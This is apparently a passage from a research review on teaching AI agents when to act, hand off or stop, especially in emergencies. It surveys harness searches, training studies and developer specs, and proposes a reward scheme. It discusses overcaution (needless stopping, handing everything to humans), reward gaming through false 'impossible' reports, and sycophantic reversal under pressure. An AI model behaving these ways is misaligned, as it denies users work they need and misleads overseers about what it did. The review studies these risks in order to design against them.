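| Stopping alone | Command line, used in the search | 45.3% → 93.8% | not counted |
| Stopping and succeeding | Command line, used in the search | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Stopping alone | Retail, used in the search | 42.2% → 60.9% | not counted |
| Stopping and succeeding | Retail, used in the search | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |
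| Stopping alone | Retail, new | 25.0% → 25.0% | 59.4% → 28.1% |
| Stopping and succeeding | Retail, new | 31.3% afterwards | 59.4% afterwards |

On the new retail tasks, selecting for stopping alone cut successes on feasible tasks from 19 to 9 out of 32 and did not increase the number of correct stops.

The two-sided objective, which adds correct stops on blocked tasks to successes on feasible ones and divides by the total number of tasks, avoided the collapse. The harness selected with this objective solved 19 of the 32 new feasible tasks and never gave up on one needlessly. It also stopped correctly on 10 of the 32 new blocked tasks, compared with 8 for the original harness, but the agent attempted each task only once, so the two extra correct stops could easily be luck. The researchers did not test correct stopping on new blocked command-line tasks.

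The objective could also be stricter. The command-line search used 64 blocked tasks and 43 feasible ones, so a harness that always stopped, and gave the right reason on the blocked tasks, would score 64/107, or 60%, compared with about 54% for the starting harness. Giving credit only when the agent gets both the blocked and the feasible task in a pair right would remove the advantage of always stopping.

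Scoring also has to establish whether it was the agent that stopped. In one condition, the harness wrote the notice abandoning the task. A simple check for such a notice would have given the agent credit on 53 of the 64 blocked tasks, although it had written none of the notices.

Traps remained the hardest cases. On 11 new retail traps, none of the harnesses stopped correctly, even under a looser score that ignored the agent's reason for stopping. This is discouraging for emergencies, where the decisive fact often emerges halfway through.

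### Changing the model itself

Studies that change the weights give more encouraging results, though in narrow settings. Lv and colleagues added damaged examples to their training data, including some in which a tool failed permanently and the agent refused to continue. The refusal rate on such failures rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Accuracy on solvable tasks with altered tools also rose, so the model had not just learned to refuse everything. Training it only to recover from errors left the refusal rate at 1.7%, which suggests that learning to recover does little to teach a model when to stop. But the model was small, its tasks were simple place searches and calculations, and the failures in the test closely resembled those in training.

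In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask for help. They removed three to five pieces of essential information from each programming or database task and provided a simulated colleague who answered only well-aimed questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when given all the information and three attempts, but 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask.

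They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, using rewards. A question that found a gap earned 0.3 points, an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, and the model got a final bonus for the share of gaps it had found. Leaving the bonus aside, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. The trained model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. However, every task had gaps, so the study can't show whether the model would ask no questions when it already had everything it needed.

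In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty for errors on trivia questions. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered 79% of the questions, even with a threshold in its instructions, and got 43% of those answers wrong. After training with a penalty that matched the threshold, it answered 28% of the questions and got 22% of those answers wrong. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers could not establish whether the matched penalty worked better than a fixed one.

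Training by reward can fail to teach a model to stop, because it compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If the model answers every time, a heavier penalty for answering lowers all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change which attempts are reinforced. The penalty can only teach stopping if the model already stops in some of its attempts.

The clearest gain came from training a separate selector to decide which answers to release, without changing the answering model. The selector released answers to 30.9% of the trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to only 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, however, the selector scored slightly worse than a system that never answered.

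### What developers ask of models in emergencies

Training also needs somebody to decide what the right response is. For emergencies, developers have written some of this down.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. A business that builds a product on Claude may restrict what Claude discusses. But whatever the business says, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere. If it does only part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly do a worse job.

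The document also warns against stopping needlessly, stating that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe". It explains why Anthropic prefers judgment to rigid rules in most cases. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as an evolving document of background values and explicit rules. Its headings include "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" and "Do not encourage self-harm", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that ChatGPT should urge teenagers to contact emergency services or crisis resources when the risk is imminent.

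Rules like these are more useful for the first reply than for later ones. An assistant instructed to refer suicidal users to help can follow that instruction and still drop the referral after one refusal, as Claude Opus 5.5 usually did in the test by Nepal and colleagues, or repeat it every time, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did. Developers still have to choose which behaviour to train.

### A training recipe

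A developer could combine these findings in six steps.

1. Build paired cases. Take a case where acting would help and change one fact so that it would not. The missing record never existed, or an ambulance crew is already doing the compressions. In some pairs, the fact should emerge only after the assistant has started. Lv and colleagues trained on software failures of this kind, but the step appears untested for medical emergencies and suicidal users.
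2. Label each case "act", "hand off" or "stand down". In software, the way the developer built the case supplies the label. For conversations, clinicians have to supply it, and the developer should set aside cases on which they disagree. Trinh and colleagues trained a model to choose between carrying on and asking, but training on all three labels together appears untested.
3. Show the model examples of good hand-offs and good stops before training it by reward, so that it sometimes produces them. Lv and colleagues' result supports teaching stops by example, though they did not go on to train that model by reward.
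4. Reward the right choice and penalize both missed and needless interventions. Researchers have tested penalties for wrong answers and needless questions, with mixed results.
5. Reward honest reports. The assistant should earn credit for naming the real obstacle and delivering whatever it did achieve, and lose credit if the record of its actions contradicts its account. Chen and colleagues used some of these checks to choose a harness. Their use as a reward for changing weights is a further step that the study did not take.
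6. Test the trained model on new kinds of case, with both feasible and blocked versions, and question its decision afterwards. Chen and colleagues did much of this for their harnesses, and it exposed the loss of useful work on the retail tasks.

The numbers in step 4 determine how cautious the assistant becomes. These invented rewards suit an emergency, where a missed intervention is much worse than a needless one:

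| What the case calls for | Assistant acts | Assistant hands off | Assistant stands down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Handing off | −1 | 1 | −9 |
| Standing down | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that doesn't know whether to act or stand down does best to stand down if the chance that acting would help is below 10%, hand off if the chance is between 10% and 50%, and act if it is higher. If nobody is available to take over, it should act whenever the chance is above 1 in 6. If it is unsure whether to hand off or stand down, it should hand off when the chance that the recipient can help is above 1 in 11. For a database repair that might destroy data, the developer could deduct 9 points for a needless attempt and 1 for stopping too soon, which would raise the threshold for acting to 90%, or to 5 in 6 if nobody could take over.

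With equal numbers of each case in the table, an assistant that handed everything off would average 0.33 points, more than one that always acted (−0.33) or always stood down (−5.67). A model that struggled to tell the cases apart might therefore learn to pass everything to a human. To prevent this, a developer would have to deduct points for the recipient's time, including the time of a crisis counsellor whom somebody else may need.

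### Giving up, shirking and giving in

An agent that learns to stop may never learn to do the tasks it avoids. If it never attempts a certain kind of task, it never earns a reward for succeeding at one, so nothing in its training corrects it. Excessive caution is a familiar side effect of safety training. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) cites research in which such training made models refuse harmless requests more often.

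Bad labels would make this worse. Suppose a developer labels a task impossible because a model has failed at it 20 times. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time, and the next model might find the task easy. It is safer to base the labels on obstacles the developer deliberately added, and to make the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it would have dropped. The agent can make these attempts in a test environment, where a failed repair harms nobody.

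An agent may also learn to call a task impossible when it is only hard. Suppose it has a 30% chance of completing a difficult but feasible task for 1 point. If a report of impossibility also earns 1 point when the checker accepts it, and the checker accepts half of false reports, a false report earns 0.5 points on average, while an honest attempt earns 0.3. Deducting 1 point for each false report the checker catches lowers the average for false reports to zero. The developer can also look for signs of this behavior, such as the agent reporting more obstacles as feasible tasks get longer.

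Finally, an assistant may reach the right decision and abandon it when the user objects. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* also cites work that links training on people's preferences to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking their agent, in neutral terms, to reconsider. Questioning helped on retail tasks, where the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. On the command line, 13.1% of its stops no longer counted as correct afterwards and none of its failures to stop became correct, though part of the loss may come from stricter scoring after the challenge.

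A frightened relative who insists that the assistant try again puts much more pressure on it than a single neutral question does. Training should include users like this, with two versions of each conversation. In one, the user only repeats the demand, and the assistant should keep to its decision. In the other, she adds a fact, such as a backup nobody had mentioned, and the assistant should reconsider.

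Pressure can also lead an assistant to give up. After the neutral challenge, Chen and colleagues' agent needlessly abandoned 2 of 86 feasible command-line tasks and 12 of 347 retail ones. A suicidal user who insists that nothing can help also puts pressure on the assistant to give up. The training example for that conversation should show the assistant staying with the user and looking for another way to reach help.
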